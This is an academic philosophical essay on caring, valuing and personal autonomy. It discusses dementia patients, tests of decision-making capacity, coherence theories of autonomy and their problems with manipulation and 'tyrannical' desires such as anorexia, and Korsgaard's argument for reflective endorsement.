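Frankfurt would say that we still haven't explained why the motive belongs to Paul and doesn't just happen inside him. Jaworska answers that a person is a single agent over time partly because their states of mind are connected. For example, they remember on Tuesday what they feared on Monday, and on Wednesday they carry out a plan they made because of it. Caring about something consists of connections like these. Paul's delight last week, his worry today and his instructions for the holiday all refer to the same hamster and depend on one another. His caring therefore helps to make him one continuing agent, so it belongs to him more deeply than his desire for sweets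 does. In a passage Hirsch quotes, Jaworska writes that such attitudes "are more strongly our own".

Like Helm's account, Jaworska's avoids the regress that troubled Frankfurt, since caring doesn't get its standing from a further attitude. Her definition excludes an addict's preoccupation with heroin, even though it organises his emotions over months. He dreads running out and is relieved when the dealer rings back, but these emotions concern getting and using the drug, not how well the heroin fares. A man who can't stop worrying about a former wife is harder to exclude, because his hopes and fears really are about her welfare, though he may wish he could be rid of them. On Jaworska's account, his concern for her is his own whatever he thinks of it. That may be right, and Velleman would probably welcome it, since he argues that people shouldn't treat unwelcome emotions as foreign to them.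 But it means that when an adult rejects one of her cares on reflection, it is no less hers.

### What people with dementia still care about

According to Hirsch, Jaworska holds that studies in developmental psychology have already established caring of this kind in children, but that the evidence for it in people with Alzheimer's disease consists of many individual cases rather than systematic documentation. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska examine one of these cases closely. In the documentary *Complaints of a Dutiful Daughter*, the filmmaker Deborah Hoffman records her mother, Doris, who has Alzheimer's disease and no longer remembers having had a child. Doris is astonished when told that she is Deborah's mother, and wonders whether they went to elementary school together or belonged to the same sorority.

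These guesses are wrong but not random, since she never supposes that Deborah is a neighbour or a former teacher. She seems to know that they are close and to be searching her remaining memories for a relationship that would explain it. She worries about whether Deborah is happy and wants her company. Trying to describe how she feels about Deborah and Deborah's partner, she says "there's something close that's still with me and I'm grateful for it".

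Franklin-Hall and Jaworska argue that a person can care about someone while having forgotten who she is, because emotional memory can outlast the memory of facts and events. The neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin studied a man known as H.M., who could form almost no new conscious memories. When his mother went into hospital for minor surgery, he soon forgot that she was there, but for days he had a sense that something was wrong.

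Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio tested the idea with a patient who retained new information for only about forty seconds. For five days, three staff members he hadn't met each played a different part. One complimented him and granted small requests, one was brusque and gave him tedious tests, and one was businesslike. Afterwards he showed no sign of recognising any of them. The researchers showed him pairs of photographs, each pairing a staff member with a stranger, and asked which person he would go to for a treat. He picked the friendly staff member 88 per cent of the time, the businesslike one 56 per cent and the unfriendly one 22 per cent.

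The experiment shows that a person's feelings can track someone he can't consciously remember, but not that he cares about anyone. A learned preference for the man with the chewing gum is very different from worrying about that man's health. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska agree, and they consider it crucial that Doris, unlike this patient, finds her daughter consciously familiar.

None of these is a clear case of caring with no practical reasoning. Tranel and Damasio's patient has very little memory to reason with, but we have no evidence that he cares about the staff. Doris plainly cares, and she also tries to work out why. Paul cares, and he has thought of a way to protect his hamster, Fluffy, while he is on holiday. But he can't yet step back and ask whether his fear that Fluffy will vanish from a closed cage is sensible. So he is a fairly good example of caring without *reflective* reasoning,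 which is the kind of reasoning Frankfurt was interested in. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska don't claim more than this, since on their definition caring shapes a person's practical reasoning.

### Is caring enough for valuing?

Other philosophers who base agency on emotion draw the boundary between caring and valuing in different places. David Shoemaker, whose work Packard discusses alongside Jaworska's, holds the view closest to Jaworska's. In "Caring, Identification, and Agency" (2003), he treats caring about something as a disposition to feel emotions that correspond to how well or badly it fares. A person's cares make up the self that governs her actions, and a motive is her own when it depends on them. Since people mostly don't choose what to care about, he thinks deciding where one stands usually means finding out what one already cares about. On this account, Paul's instructions to his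 grandmother are already his own because they come from his concern for Fluffy.

Helm agrees that caring needs no reflection, but he thinks a creature can care about things without having values. He calls such creatures *emotional wantons* because they have no concern about what they care about. To value something, in his sense, is to care about caring about it. Someone who values courage is proud when she acts bravely and ashamed when she doesn't. These emotions are about her own motives, and through them she has a sense of what kind of person it is worth being.

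Helm denies that this is a demand for reflective reasoning, although it sounds like one. A woman brought up in the 1950s to keep house may take great pride in doing it well without ever having considered whether to do it. He thinks deliberation helps people articulate, refine and criticise their values, and that we shouldn't confuse this with having them. By his standard, Paul doesn't yet value Fluffy's welfare, although he may be coming to value it if he is one day ashamed of having forgotten the food. Martha probably does value helping, since she feels satisfied after each session.

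Jeffrey Seidman objects that emotions alone are not enough for valuing. He holds that valuing just is caring, but his account of caring is more demanding than Jaworska's. In "Valuing and Caring" (2009), he argues that a person who cares about something must also be disposed to believe that it gives her reasons for acting and feeling as she does. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska reject this condition. They hold that someone may see an action as one to be done because it would help something she cares about, even while she explicitly believes that the action isn't worth performing.

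How much Seidman and Jaworska disagree depends on what it takes to believe that one has a reason. If Paul needs the concept of a reason, and some idea that reasons can be good or bad, then he doesn't meet Seidman's condition, and neither do most small children. The philosopher Niko Kolodny accepts a similar result about love, and concludes that children without such concepts feel only a "love by analogy" for their parents. But if Paul only needs to see Fluffy's possible illness as calling for a visit to the cage, he meets the condition easily. Seidman's objection threatens Jaworska's view only on the more demanding reading, and it is doubtful that parents should accept Kolodny's conclusion about their children just to preserve a definition.

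Franklin-Hall and Jaworska also respond to readers who still think that love must involve valuing. They first say that caring is a third kind of attitude, between desiring and valuing, and is sophisticated enough to be characteristic of persons. They add that Doris is grateful for her closeness to Deborah, so the caring itself is important to her. Finally, they suggest that for a person to value something, it may be enough that the question of what justifies her attitude occurs to her, even if she has no stable answer. The question does occur to Doris, who assumes that her feelings must make sense somehow and keeps looking for the explanation.

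That last suggestion is a large concession to the constitutive view. Doris qualifies because she has begun to reason about her attachment, though her memory keeps her from finishing. Paul would not qualify, because the question hasn't occurred to him. The suggestion is meant only for people who are unconvinced by the first two replies, and it is unnecessary if caring is all that self-government requires.

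### Letting other people do the reasoning

If Martha still has values but can no longer plan, someone else could plan for her. Jaworska draws this conclusion about autonomy in her 1999 paper. A patient's family or carers may do the reasoning that turns her values into decisions. Martha can't register for a study or get to the right clinic on the right day, but a member of staff can arrange both and find out whether a particular study suits her.

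Healthy people also divide the work this way. A woman who wants to leave money to a hospital may not know how to draw up a trust, but nobody thinks the gift is less hers because a solicitor arranged it.

Sometimes the helper has to oppose what the patient wants. Jaworska discusses a man with dementia who badly wants a new truck and fails to see that paying for it would endanger his grandchildren's financial security, which he values. His family should first try to persuade him. If that fails, they can stop the purchase and justify doing so by something *he* cares about. A relative who simply thought trucks were a waste of money would not have that justification.

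This helps specify the supporter's role in *supported decision-making*, an arrangement in which people with cognitive impairments make decisions with help from others they trust. Advocates first designed it for people whose impairments are stable, and some now want to extend it to dementia. A supporter can easily abuse the position by coaxing a patient into preferences that benefit the supporter. A rule that he must serve what the patient values would forbid that, but it would be hard to enforce because he also interprets her values. Unlike the woman with the solicitor, Martha can't read the documents and sack the person helping her.

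Some kinds of reasoning are also harder to hand over to someone else than finding the means to an end. Suppose a research session falls on the afternoon when Martha's daughter visits, and Martha can't keep both in mind long enough to compare them. A carer who chooses for her has to decide which matters more. Her emotions may guide him, if she is miserable for a day after missing her daughter and only briefly cross about missing the session. (Doris, similarly, seems to recognise that Deborah is a more important connection for her than Deborah's partner.) Where Martha's emotions don't favour either, he is adding a priority that she never had.

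Hirsch thinks the cares of people like Martha and Paul are a form of autonomy, and that others owe them help in acting on these cares. For a patient like Martha, this help can include pictures and plain language, extra time with staff she trusts, and sometimes carrying out her projects almost entirely for her. The University Hospital in Geneva, for example, uses comics to explain medical terms to adults with intellectual disabilities. A small child instead mainly needs adults to take his concerns seriously and give him chances to act on them. Paul's grandmother can explain that hamsters don't vanish from closed cages and still promise to check. But Hirsch would not give Martha the right to consent to treatment or refuse it, because Martha can't adequately understand and assess the information.

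### Tests of decision-making capacity

Doctors in the United States usually decide who has that right by means of the *four-abilities model*, which the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso developed with colleagues. A patient has the capacity to make a medical decision if she has enough of each ability. Hawkins (2023), in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, explains what the assessors look for:

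- *Understanding*: she can grasp the relevant facts and repeat them in her own words.
- *Appreciation*: she believes that the facts are true of her. A man in intensive care who follows what his doctors say, but thinks he is fine and that they aren't doctors, fails here.
- *Reasoning*: she can consider several outcomes and see to some extent what they mean for her own concerns. The standard is so low, Hawkins remarks, that many philosophers would hardly recognise it as reasoning.
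- *Choice*: she can reach a decision and communicate it.

Assessors are not supposed to judge the decision itself. A patient who has the four abilities may refuse treatment for reasons the doctor finds bizarre.

Many critics think the test for capacity pays too little attention to emotions and values. In a case Hawkins adapts from Jodi Halpern, Donna is a visual artist in her fifties with diabetes. She has many friends, enjoys her life, and adjusted well after surgeons amputated one of her legs. She prepares calmly for the second amputation, but just after the operation she accepts only comfort care and refuses even routine antibiotics. Her husband has visited the hospital to tell her he is leaving her. Donna passes the test because she understands the risk and her refusal fits what she currently wants. Within days she dies of an infection. Hawkins thinks Donna should have failed, and proposes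 that capacity is the ability to track one's own interests about as well as most people can.

Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, would instead add a fifth ability, which they divide into four components: having values, having access to them, using them in practical reasoning, and acting on the result. Their example is someone deciding whether to have a flu vaccination. She values her own health and that of the people around her, applies these values to the choice, ranks them above the inconvenience of a trip to the clinic, and goes.

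Illness can interfere with any of the components. A severely depressed man may refuse treatment because he doesn't care what happens, so he has nothing to reason from. A woman who wants to be treated may be so afraid of needles that she temporarily can't draw on anything else she values. This may also be what happened to Donna. For two days, a patient with schizophrenia agrees to a pacemaker when he talks to a reassuring senior cardiologist and refuses when a junior doctor comes to take him to the operating room. Harcarik and colleagues say that his practical reasoning is impaired, because his mood at each moment determines what he decides.

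The test doesn't require explicit deliberation. Competent people often decide automatically, and the test allows this as long as the basis of the decision, including the values behind it, could be reconstructed. Not every lapse counts, since otherwise most people would fail at some point. An impairment removes capacity only if it is substantial and comes from a dysfunction of the mind or brain. Appelbaum doubts that different assessors would reach the same verdict with a test like this, and Harcarik and colleagues admit that they have no data yet.

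Their "ability to value" doesn't commit them to the constitutive view, because they list having values separately from reasoning with them. A patient can therefore have values and still lack the ability to value. They define a value as something a person thinks matters whether or not she wants it, which is close to Jaworska's first mark. They could agree with Jaworska that Martha values helping others, but unlike her, they think that without practical reasoning Martha has no right to make the decision herself.

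In many cases this makes no difference to what happens. On Jaworska's view, the family should stop the truck purchase because it threatens something the man values. The standard of Harcarik and colleagues, if extended from medicine to money, would have someone else make the choice because he can't apply his values to it. If a relative then set up a trust that made the grandchildren secure, Jaworska's reason for interfering would no longer apply, and the family should probably help the man buy the truck if he still wanted it. But his reasoning would be no better than before, so by the other standard the decision still wouldn't be his. Whoever made it might well let him have the truck, but only because they judged that to be in his interests.

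The two proposals differ more seriously over a document like Margo's. Imagine that Martha, before her illness, had written that she never wanted to take part in medical experiments. Jaworska would give authority to the value Martha has now, and would expect her carers to find her a safe study. Harcarik and colleagues would ask whether Martha can weigh the study's risks against its possible benefits. If she can't, her eagerness is not a competent decision and can't cancel the earlier one. Someone else must then decide how much her eagerness should count against what she wrote. *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* reports that philosophers have mostly given priority to the document in such conflicts, while clinicians tend to follow the patient's current preferences.

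## Coherence theories of autonomy

When Martha's wish to join a study conflicts with what she wrote before her illness, her caregivers have to decide which one represents her. Healthy people face a similar question when their motives conflict. On a coherence theory of autonomy, a person governs herself when the motive she acts on fits the states that make up her point of view. Reasoning would then have an obvious role in making a person's attitudes fit together, since they rarely do so by luck. But other processes, some of them sinister, may also make attitudes fit.

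### What a motive has to fit

The theories share the intuition, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an action isn't fully a person's own if she occupies a standpoint from which she repudiates it even as she performs it. They disagree about what makes up that standpoint. For example, Frankfurt proposes higher-order desires, while Jaworska proposes caring.

Watson explains self-government in terms of evaluative judgement. *Free Agency* distinguishes a person's *valuational system*, the considerations that combine with her factual beliefs to yield judgements about what to do all things considered, from her *motivational system*, the considerations that actually move her. A humiliated squash player may have an urge to swing his racquet at his opponent that has no counterpart in his valuational system. If he acts on that urge, he acts intentionally but doesn't govern himself.

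In "Praise, Blame and the Whole Self" (1999), Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder ask how well a motive is integrated into a person's whole psychology, without privileging any one kind of attitude. A well-integrated motive is deep and doesn't conflict with the person's other deep beliefs and desires. They developed the idea to explain when people deserve praise or blame, but it also serves as an account of which motives are a person's own.

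Arpaly and Schroeder's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn. In Twain's novel, Huck believes that helping his companion Jim escape slavery is theft, and he decides to turn him in. When he gets the chance he can't do it, and he lies to protect Jim. Huck concludes that he is weak and wicked. By Watson's standard he has failed to govern himself, because his action contradicts his judgement. Frankfurt can't easily say that Huck governs himself either, since Huck, unlike the mother who couldn't give up her child, isn't glad about what he has done. But his friendship with Jim has come to shape much of what he notices and feels, whereas his belief about theft is local morality he has never thought through. Arpaly and Schroeder can therefore say that the lie expresses Huck better than his judgement does.

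That seems the right verdict on Huck, and it is a problem for the view that a person's considered judgements always represent her. But relying on integration makes the account less precise, because integration is a matter of degree and a prejudice can be as well integrated as a friendship.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that on a strict coherence theory, neither the origin nor the content of a person's attitudes matters to whether they govern themselves. The attitudes needn't be well informed or especially rational, and the person needn't have done anything to acquire them. An addict who doesn't object to his addiction can govern himself even if he couldn't resist the drug.

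### Ekstrom's definitions

Reasoning has a more definite place in the theory that Ekstrom (1993), in *A coherence theory of autonomy*, proposed. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, defends a modified version and sets out her terms:

- A *preference* is a desire that a certain first-order desire be effective in moving one to act, formed in accordance with one's own conception of the good.
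- An *acceptance* is a belief formed in accordance with one's own conception of the true.
- A person's *character system* at a time consists of her preferences at that time together with the propositions she then accepts.
- A preference is *personally authorized* if it coheres with her character system.

She acts autonomously when she acts on a first-order desire and has a personally authorized preference for that desire to be effective. What remains is to say when a preference coheres. It does so if, judged by her character system, one of two things holds:

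- (i) it is more valuable for her to prefer the desire in question than to prefer a competing desire; or
- (ii) it is as valuable for her to prefer that desire together with some further, neutralizing desire as it is to prefer the competing one.

Suppose the sister wants to visit her brother on Thursday and also wants to go to choir practice. If he has had a bad week, the visit may be more valuable to her, and her preference for it coheres under (i). After a good week, choir practice may seem slightly more valuable to her than a visit. But she could take a recording and learn her part at his flat. If a visit with the recording is as valuable to her as choir practice, her wish to use the recording neutralizes the competition, and her preference for the visit coheres under (ii).

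Pugh takes Ekstrom's phrase "more valuable to prefer" to refer to the value of what a person wants, not the usefulness of wanting it. If someone threatened to torture the sister unless she preferred choir, the preference would be useful to her, but choir itself would be no better.

The theory may avoid the regress of higher-order desires. Velleman once argued that whatever plays the role of the agent must direct her critical reflection, so she can never review it. He proposed that a motive shared by all agents plays this role, and later described it as an inclination to make sense of oneself. Pugh doubts that everyone we call an agent has this inclination, and he rejects the assumption that something must be exempt from review. The sister can question her preference for visiting in the light of her concern for her children, and on another day question how she treats her children in the light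 of what she has learned from looking after her brother. She can review any of her attitudes this way without needing one that supports all the others.

Ekstrom also needs to explain why the attitudes that cohere should count as the person's central self. Evanston's *Perpetual Openness* (2023) finds three reasons in Ekstrom's paper: such attitudes last because they support one another, people are most willing to defend them, and people can act on them without inner conflict. These are good grounds for expecting the attitudes to be stable but weaker grounds for calling them the person's own, since a set of convictions can be stable because its holder has never met anyone who disagreed with her.

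### Does reasoning have to produce the fit?

Ekstrom makes reasoning part of her definition of a preference. A craving, even a craving to go on having cravings, isn't a preference in her sense, because the person didn't form it in seeking the good. The evaluation involved in forming a preference needn't be conscious, but Pugh stresses that it must have taken place at some point. The modest constitutive view is weaker, since it requires only the capacity to evaluate.

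But Ekstrom places this demand on each preference separately. Whether the preferences cohere depends on how valuable they are by the standards of the whole system, and nobody has to have made that comparison. Two women might have the same character system. One spent years working out how her religious faith, her job as a nurse and her duties to her parents fit together. The other picked up the same outlook from an aunt, assessing each part as it came, and by luck the parts don't conflict. By Ekstrom's definitions, they are equally self-governing.

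Evanston therefore classes Ekstrom's theory as *structural*, meaning that a person's attitudes need only be arranged in the right way. A *procedural* theory also requires that she reached that arrangement through a suitable process, usually reflection, or is at least capable of that process. Ekstrom writes that a person acting on an authorized preference "can give many reasons" for her act, but Evanston replies that the person draws those reasons from evaluations she already has, which leaves open how she came to have them. Evanston also notes that Ekstrom counts the ability to refashion one's character as part of the self but hardly explains how anyone would use it.

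It is reasonable to require that the sister be able to repair the arrangement when it breaks down, say when her own child falls ill and she no longer has enough evenings. Requiring that reasoning produce the whole arrangement would be too much, because her sense of what she owes her brother, her dislike of fuss and her knack for dealing with landlords have grown together over years without much thought. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *responsiveness-to-reasoning* theories, the ability to repair the arrangement is essential, because a person's endorsements get their authority from the reasoning that supports them.

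*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* defends the opposite conclusion with a dilemma. If self-appraisal requires little, there are fatal counterexamples, and if it requires a lot, too few people count as autonomous. The paper concludes that no procedure of rational reflection can confer autonomy. Instead, autonomy comes from acting on substantive commitments, and care links a person's passing desires to what she values. The dilemma counts against the view that reflection is the source of autonomy, but it doesn't show that a person could keep several cares in order without reasoning. We need a clearer idea of what it means for cares to be in order before we can assess that claim.

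### Coherence as satisfying constraints

In the 1990s Paul Thagard and Elijah Millgram defined coherence in a way that a computer could calculate. They were studying how people choose between plans, and they treated a decision as a problem of fitting goals and actions together.

The model starts with a set of elements, which can be goals or possible actions. A positive link joins two elements that support each other and a negative link joins two that conflict. Each link has a weight for its strength. The task is to divide the elements into an accepted set $A$ and a rejected set $R$. A positive link is satisfied when both its ends fall on the same side, whether accepted or rejected, and a negative link when its ends fall on different sides. The coherence of a division is the total weight of the links it satisfies:

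$$W(A,R) = \sum_{\substack{\text{positive links}\\ \text{same side}}} w_{ij} \;+ \sum_{\substack{\text{negative links}\\ \text{different sides}}} w_{ij}$$

The most coherent division is the one with the highest total.

In an invented case, a university in another city has offered a woman a place, and her father, who lives near her, is ill. The elements are taking the degree (*a*), looking after her father (*b*), moving (*c*) and staying (*d*). Moving supports taking the degree with weight 3, and staying supports looking after her father with weight 4. Taking the degree and looking after her father support each other with weight 1, because he is proud of her studies and she might earn enough later to help him. Moving and staying conflict with weight 5.

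If she accepts the degree and the move and rejects the rest, she satisfies the link between the degree and the move (3), the link between her father's care and staying (4, because she has rejected both), and the conflict between moving and staying (5). The total is 12, and no other division scores higher. But she also scores 12 if she accepts her father's care and staying and rejects the degree and the move, because this satisfies the same two links and the same conflict.

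The coherence score depends only on which elements are on the same side, so swapping the accepted and rejected sets never changes it, whatever the numbers. Judged by fit alone, a person who reversed everything they accept and reject would be just as coherent as before.

We can break the tie by adding a bonus for accepting something she already cares about. The table lists the scores for several choices under different bonuses.

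| What she accepts | No bonus | Father 2, degree 1 | Degree 2, father 1 | 3 for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father and staying | 12 | 14 | 13 | 15 |
| Degree and moving | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Degree, father and staying | 10 | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| All four | 8 | 11 | 11 | 14 |

If she cares more about her father, staying with him wins by 14 to 13. If we swap the bonuses, the degree and the move win by the same margin. The links are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what she cared about to begin with. Thagard and Millgram themselves give some goals a priority that doesn't come from their fit with other goals.

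A defender of reasoning could say that we have left out the facts. Perhaps her father has a year to live, which favours staying. But to put this fact into the model, we have to link it to looking after him and give the link a weight, which already reflects how much his last year matters to her. Someone indifferent to him would accept the same fact and draw no such link. The defender could also say that the bonuses come from earlier reasoning. They may, but if that reasoning also worked by seeking coherence, it needed bonuses of its own, so some of her cares must have come from something other than such reasoning.

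Coherence therefore seems to need prior cares, as a defender of the consulting view would expect. The constitutive view can also allow for them, since it doesn't require reasoning to come first. The argument also leaves open whether reasoning that involves more than looking for fit could supply a starting point.

In the last column of the table, where she cares strongly about both ends, the best arrangement is to stay and keep the degree among her goals, although staying gets in its way. The most coherent person in this sense may still have a goal that conflicts with what she does, so coherence needn't amount to wholeheartedness.

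People also don't have to find the best division by deliberating. With four elements there are only 16 ways to divide them, but with thirty there are more than a billion. Thagard used networks in which linked elements raise or lower one another's activation until the network settles, and a brain might do something similar without the person making any inferences. Psychologists have found signs of such settling in experiments on how people make decisions.

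### Acting out of character

If a person governs herself only when her motive fits her character, it seems she cannot govern herself when she acts out of character. Yet people sometimes admire such acts. For example, a timid clerk who has never contradicted anyone might hear his manager humiliating an apprentice and shout at the manager to stop, surprising everyone, including himself.

Ekstrom can explain the clerk better than it first appears, because her character system contains what a person prefers and accepts, not what he usually does. If the clerk has always thought cruelty vile, his outburst may fit his system better than his years of silence did. He would be harder for her to explain if nothing in his outlook had favoured speaking up and his view of himself changed only afterwards.

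Pugh accepts change in a person as long as it is gradual. He compares it to rebuilding a raft at sea, an image from Otto Neurath. Each new part has to fit the existing structure, and replacing everything at once would break the continuity of the person. This account works for someone who slowly loses her faith, but not for someone who converts suddenly. Evanston argues that a coherence theorist has nothing to say about such transformations, because the theorist's only standard is the self that the person is leaving behind.

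Pugh revised the theory to allow for smaller departures from a person's judgment about what is best. He imagines Jim, who values both a career in medicine and time with his family. After much thought, Jim judges that acting on his desire for family time would be slightly more valuable, but he pursues medicine anyway. On Ekstrom's definition Jim isn't autonomous, because a competing preference outweighs his preference for medicine. Pugh finds this implausible. He requires only that a person have *sufficient* reason for her preference in the light of her character system, so Jim can be autonomous while doing something he considers slightly worse.

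Pugh treats ties in the same way. Paul Hughes argued that a person torn between two options isn't autonomous whichever she chooses, because no single self directs her. Pugh answers that once she has picked one, she still has good reasons for her action, even if she had no reason to prefer it to the other. The woman with the university place and the sick father could then be autonomous whether she went or stayed. This seems right, and it weakens the objection that, on this theory, only people with very orderly values are autonomous.

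Suzy Killmister's challenge concerns a motive that a person considers irrational but part of her real self. A patient with anorexia might regard her desire not to eat as irrational, yet take it as a reason not to eat because she sees it as part of who she is. Killmister thinks such a person is autonomous in one respect and not in another. Pugh replies that this assumes people have a fixed inner self to discover, whatever they think of it. He thinks people partly shape themselves by deciding which of their traits to bring forward, and that a trait the patient herself sees no value in can't be a basis for autonomous choice. But Huck presumably saw no value in his loyalty either, so Pugh's view has the same problem with Huck as Watson's, because it makes value judgements decisive.

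### Implanted coherence

Manipulation poses the opposite problem, since it can give a person attitudes that fit together perfectly but hardly seem to be hers. *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (Gough, 2025) discusses Alfred Mele's example of two philosophy students. Ann works at philosophy all the time. Beth is promising but has other interests, so her professors enlist neuroscientists to brainwash her, changing her hierarchy of values until she is psychologically identical to Ann. Beth then abandons her hobbies and devotes herself to her studies.

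If Ann's attitudes cohere, so do Beth's. A strict coherence theorist therefore has to give the same verdict on both, but most people would hesitate to say that Beth now governs herself.

Mele responds by looking at how Beth got her values. On his account, as Gough reports it, an attitude is authentic only if nobody and nothing compelled the person to have it, and Beth's attitudes don't meet this condition. Mele also requires an autonomous person to be capable of reflecting critically on her desires and changing them as a result. Beth has this capacity as much as Ann does, so the requirement about compulsion is what separates the two students.

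But few people choose their starting values. Gough points out that people absorb religious feelings, moral convictions and even a preferred brand of toothpaste from those around them. The sister learned to look after her brother before she was able to question it. Anyone who adds a condition about history must explain what, besides speed, distinguishes a childhood like hers from what happened to Beth.

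John Christman tries to do this by asking what the person herself would think of the history. In his 2009 account, she considers an adequate description of how she came to have the attitude, and reflects on it critically in a variety of conditions. The attitude is authentic if she wouldn't then be alienated from it. Being alienated from it means feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. Her reflection must also be free of distorting factors, such as drugs, torture, intimidation and some kinds of education. The sister would very likely pass, since she would probably be grateful to her parents if she were told that she visits her brother because they taught her to look after him.

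Beth's case is less clear. She might be horrified to learn about the neuroscientists, but if she now thinks as Ann does, she may regard her old hobbies as a waste of time and be glad someone intervened. Christman could answer that the brainwashing distorts her reflection. He would then need to explain what counts as distortion without just appealing to its unwelcome source, and his list of examples doesn't do that.

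According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who made the argument about Margo) first held that a person lacks autonomy if other people have influenced her so decisively that we wouldn't regard her identification with her motives as her own choice. He later dropped this historical condition and suggested that she need only be capable of changing her preferences in the light of uncompelled reflection.

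Pugh accepts that Beth is autonomous after the brainwashing, provided her new character system is coherent. In his view, the deep wrong was changing her system without her consent. This position is more plausible than it sounds, because he can deny that the change itself was an exercise of Beth's autonomy, since someone replaced much of her character at once, and still respect the decisions she makes ten years later. If she then wanted a career in philosophy, it would be strange to stop her because of what her professors had done.

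The close similarity between Ann and Beth matters most for the dispute about values. Beth worries about her essays, is ashamed of sloppy work and can defend the life of a philosopher as well as Ann can. Both the consulting view and the constitutive view imply that she now values philosophy. Historical conditions on autonomy may show that a person can value something without having come to value it autonomously.

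### Tyrannical coherence

Gough describes a threat to coherence theories that involves no outside manipulator. In what he calls *tyrannical coherence*, one emotion or desire gains so much power over a person that her other attitudes change to agree with it. His main example is anorexia nervosa, though he makes this claim only about a significant group of patients, not about most of them.

Such a patient often chose to lose weight before she became ill, and nobody compelled her. The desire then gets out of control, and her other beliefs and desires give way when they conflict with it. In extreme cases, a patient who has to face the conflict between losing weight and staying alive gives up her desire to live and reports that she doesn't mind dying. She identifies with her desire to lose weight, wants it to move her, and still endorses it after doctors explain how it developed. By then, any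 remaining wish to live looks out of place in her character.

The constraint model shows why this is awkward. Its score measures only how well the final arrangement fits together, so an arrangement gets the same score whether many elements adjusted to one another or one forced the rest to change.

Theories that add a historical condition don't obviously do better. The desire began in an ordinary way, so Mele can't easily say that anyone compelled it. A critic might blame a society that prizes thinness, but as Gough observes, social pressure also shapes countless harmless attitudes. Christman could call the overwhelming desire a distorting factor, but would still have to explain why it distorts.

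Pugh leans towards accepting that such a patient's refusal of treatment should carry legal weight. His other reply is that she gives weight loss disproportionate importance because her beliefs about what is valuable no longer track the truth reliably. This builds on another of his changes to Ekstrom's theory, the requirement that acceptances be rationally held. He had in mind severely depressed people who can't give any cogent reason for thinking their lives worthless and don't respond to evidence that others care about them. Gough objects that if doctors may decide whether a patient gives her goals the right weight, they are judging the content of her values and not how she makes decisions. The objection doesn't quite fit the depressed patient, since we can observe, without first deciding what her life is worth, that she ignores evidence. It is stronger when a patient answers every argument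 fluently and simply ranks thinness above survival.

Gough proposes a further necessary condition on autonomy, *non-tyranny*: a person must be able to resist the influence of any given affective state on her decision. (He uses "affective" broadly, for emotions, moods, desires and values.) She can resist by changing the state or by keeping it from affecting what she does. Three features can deprive her of this ability:

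- *Fixity*: the state doesn't respond to her other attitudes, even when they weigh overwhelmingly against it.
- *Direct motivational force*: resisting it is an exhausting struggle.
- *Inner influence*: it changes her other beliefs and desires to suit itself.

A fixed desire is harmless on its own. Gough expects always to want to smoke, but he quit long ago and can now notice the desire and move on. A fixed desire becomes tyrannical when combined with either of the other features, as it did when he had just quit and the craving came with plausible arguments that one cigarette wouldn't hurt. Someone can also fail the condition without a fixed desire, if a sudden urge makes him kick a dog before he has had a chance to reject the urge.

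This explains the difference between the patient and Beth. Once the neuroscientists have gone, Beth's attitudes influence one another in the normal way, whereas a single desire continues to dominate the patient's. The diagnosis is good, but Gough assumes without argument that it is unacceptable to let such patients refuse treatment if there is a principled alternative. Gough therefore explains why the patient would lack autonomy, but gives anyone who, like Pugh, is willing to respect her refusal little argument that she does lack it.

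Non-tyranny makes self-government depend on being able to change or hold back one's own attitudes. Gough doesn't say that reasoning must do this, so the condition doesn't clearly support the constitutive view. His father smoked from the age of 12 and for years wanted to stop but couldn't. He quit when he had children, because one emotion checked another: worry about endangering them gave him a strength he had lacked. Gough considers his condition compatible with Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions, provided that reason isn't the slave of just one.

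The condition is harder to reconcile with Frankfurt's example of a mother who cannot bring herself to give up her child. If she really can't resist her love, non-tyranny implies that she doesn't govern herself, whereas Frankfurt thinks she governs herself as fully as she ever does. Gough distinguishes being unable to resist an attitude from refusing to resist it. He is a committed vegan who could easily eat meat but won't. His other attitudes support this commitment, and he would reconsider it given proof that animals don't suffer. But the mother, by hypothesis, is unable to resist her love.

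The mother may differ from the patient in her responsiveness rather than in her power to resist. If the house were on fire and she could save her child only by handing him to a stranger for good, the same love that makes her keep him would make her let him go. Her love responds to what happens to him and to much else that she cares about. The patient's desire to lose weight does not change even when her life is at stake, and everything else changes instead.

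## The argument that values need reflective endorsement

A mother can respond out of love to everything that happens to her child without deliberating. But she can still ask whether to do what her love prompts her to do, and the best-known argument for the constitutive view starts from that fact. Christine Korsgaard developed the argument from Kant's ethics and presented it in lectures at Cambridge in 1992. She wanted to explain how anything can give a person a reason or an obligation, so the argument's implications for values have to be worked out.

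### From impulses to practical identities

Korsgaard imagines a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Among his papers, the lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily suppress it, but she hates injustice and would disapprove of herself. But she has also read Hume, and accepts his view that people disapprove of unjust acts because such acts *generally* damage a useful institution. This act would damage nothing, so her disapproval now seems poorly grounded to her, and she wonders whether to do whatever would be most useful. Yet she can also ask why usefulness should move her. She feels drawn to it, just as she felt drawn to honesty, and neither feeling settles whether she should act on it.

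Korsgaard thinks that any human being can end up in the lawyer's position. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Human beings can turn their attention to their own impulses, and so stand back from them.
2. Once a person has stood back from an impulse, it no longer settles what she does. While she reflects, she needs a reason to act on it.
3. An impulse gives her a reason if it survives reflection, which means that on reflection she endorses acting on it.
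4. To endorse some impulses and reject others, she needs a principle. She must adopt it herself, because she could question any principle that came from outside her will.
5. The principle she adopts expresses her *practical identity*, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living.
6. Her reasons therefore come from her practical identities, and her obligations come from what those identities forbid.

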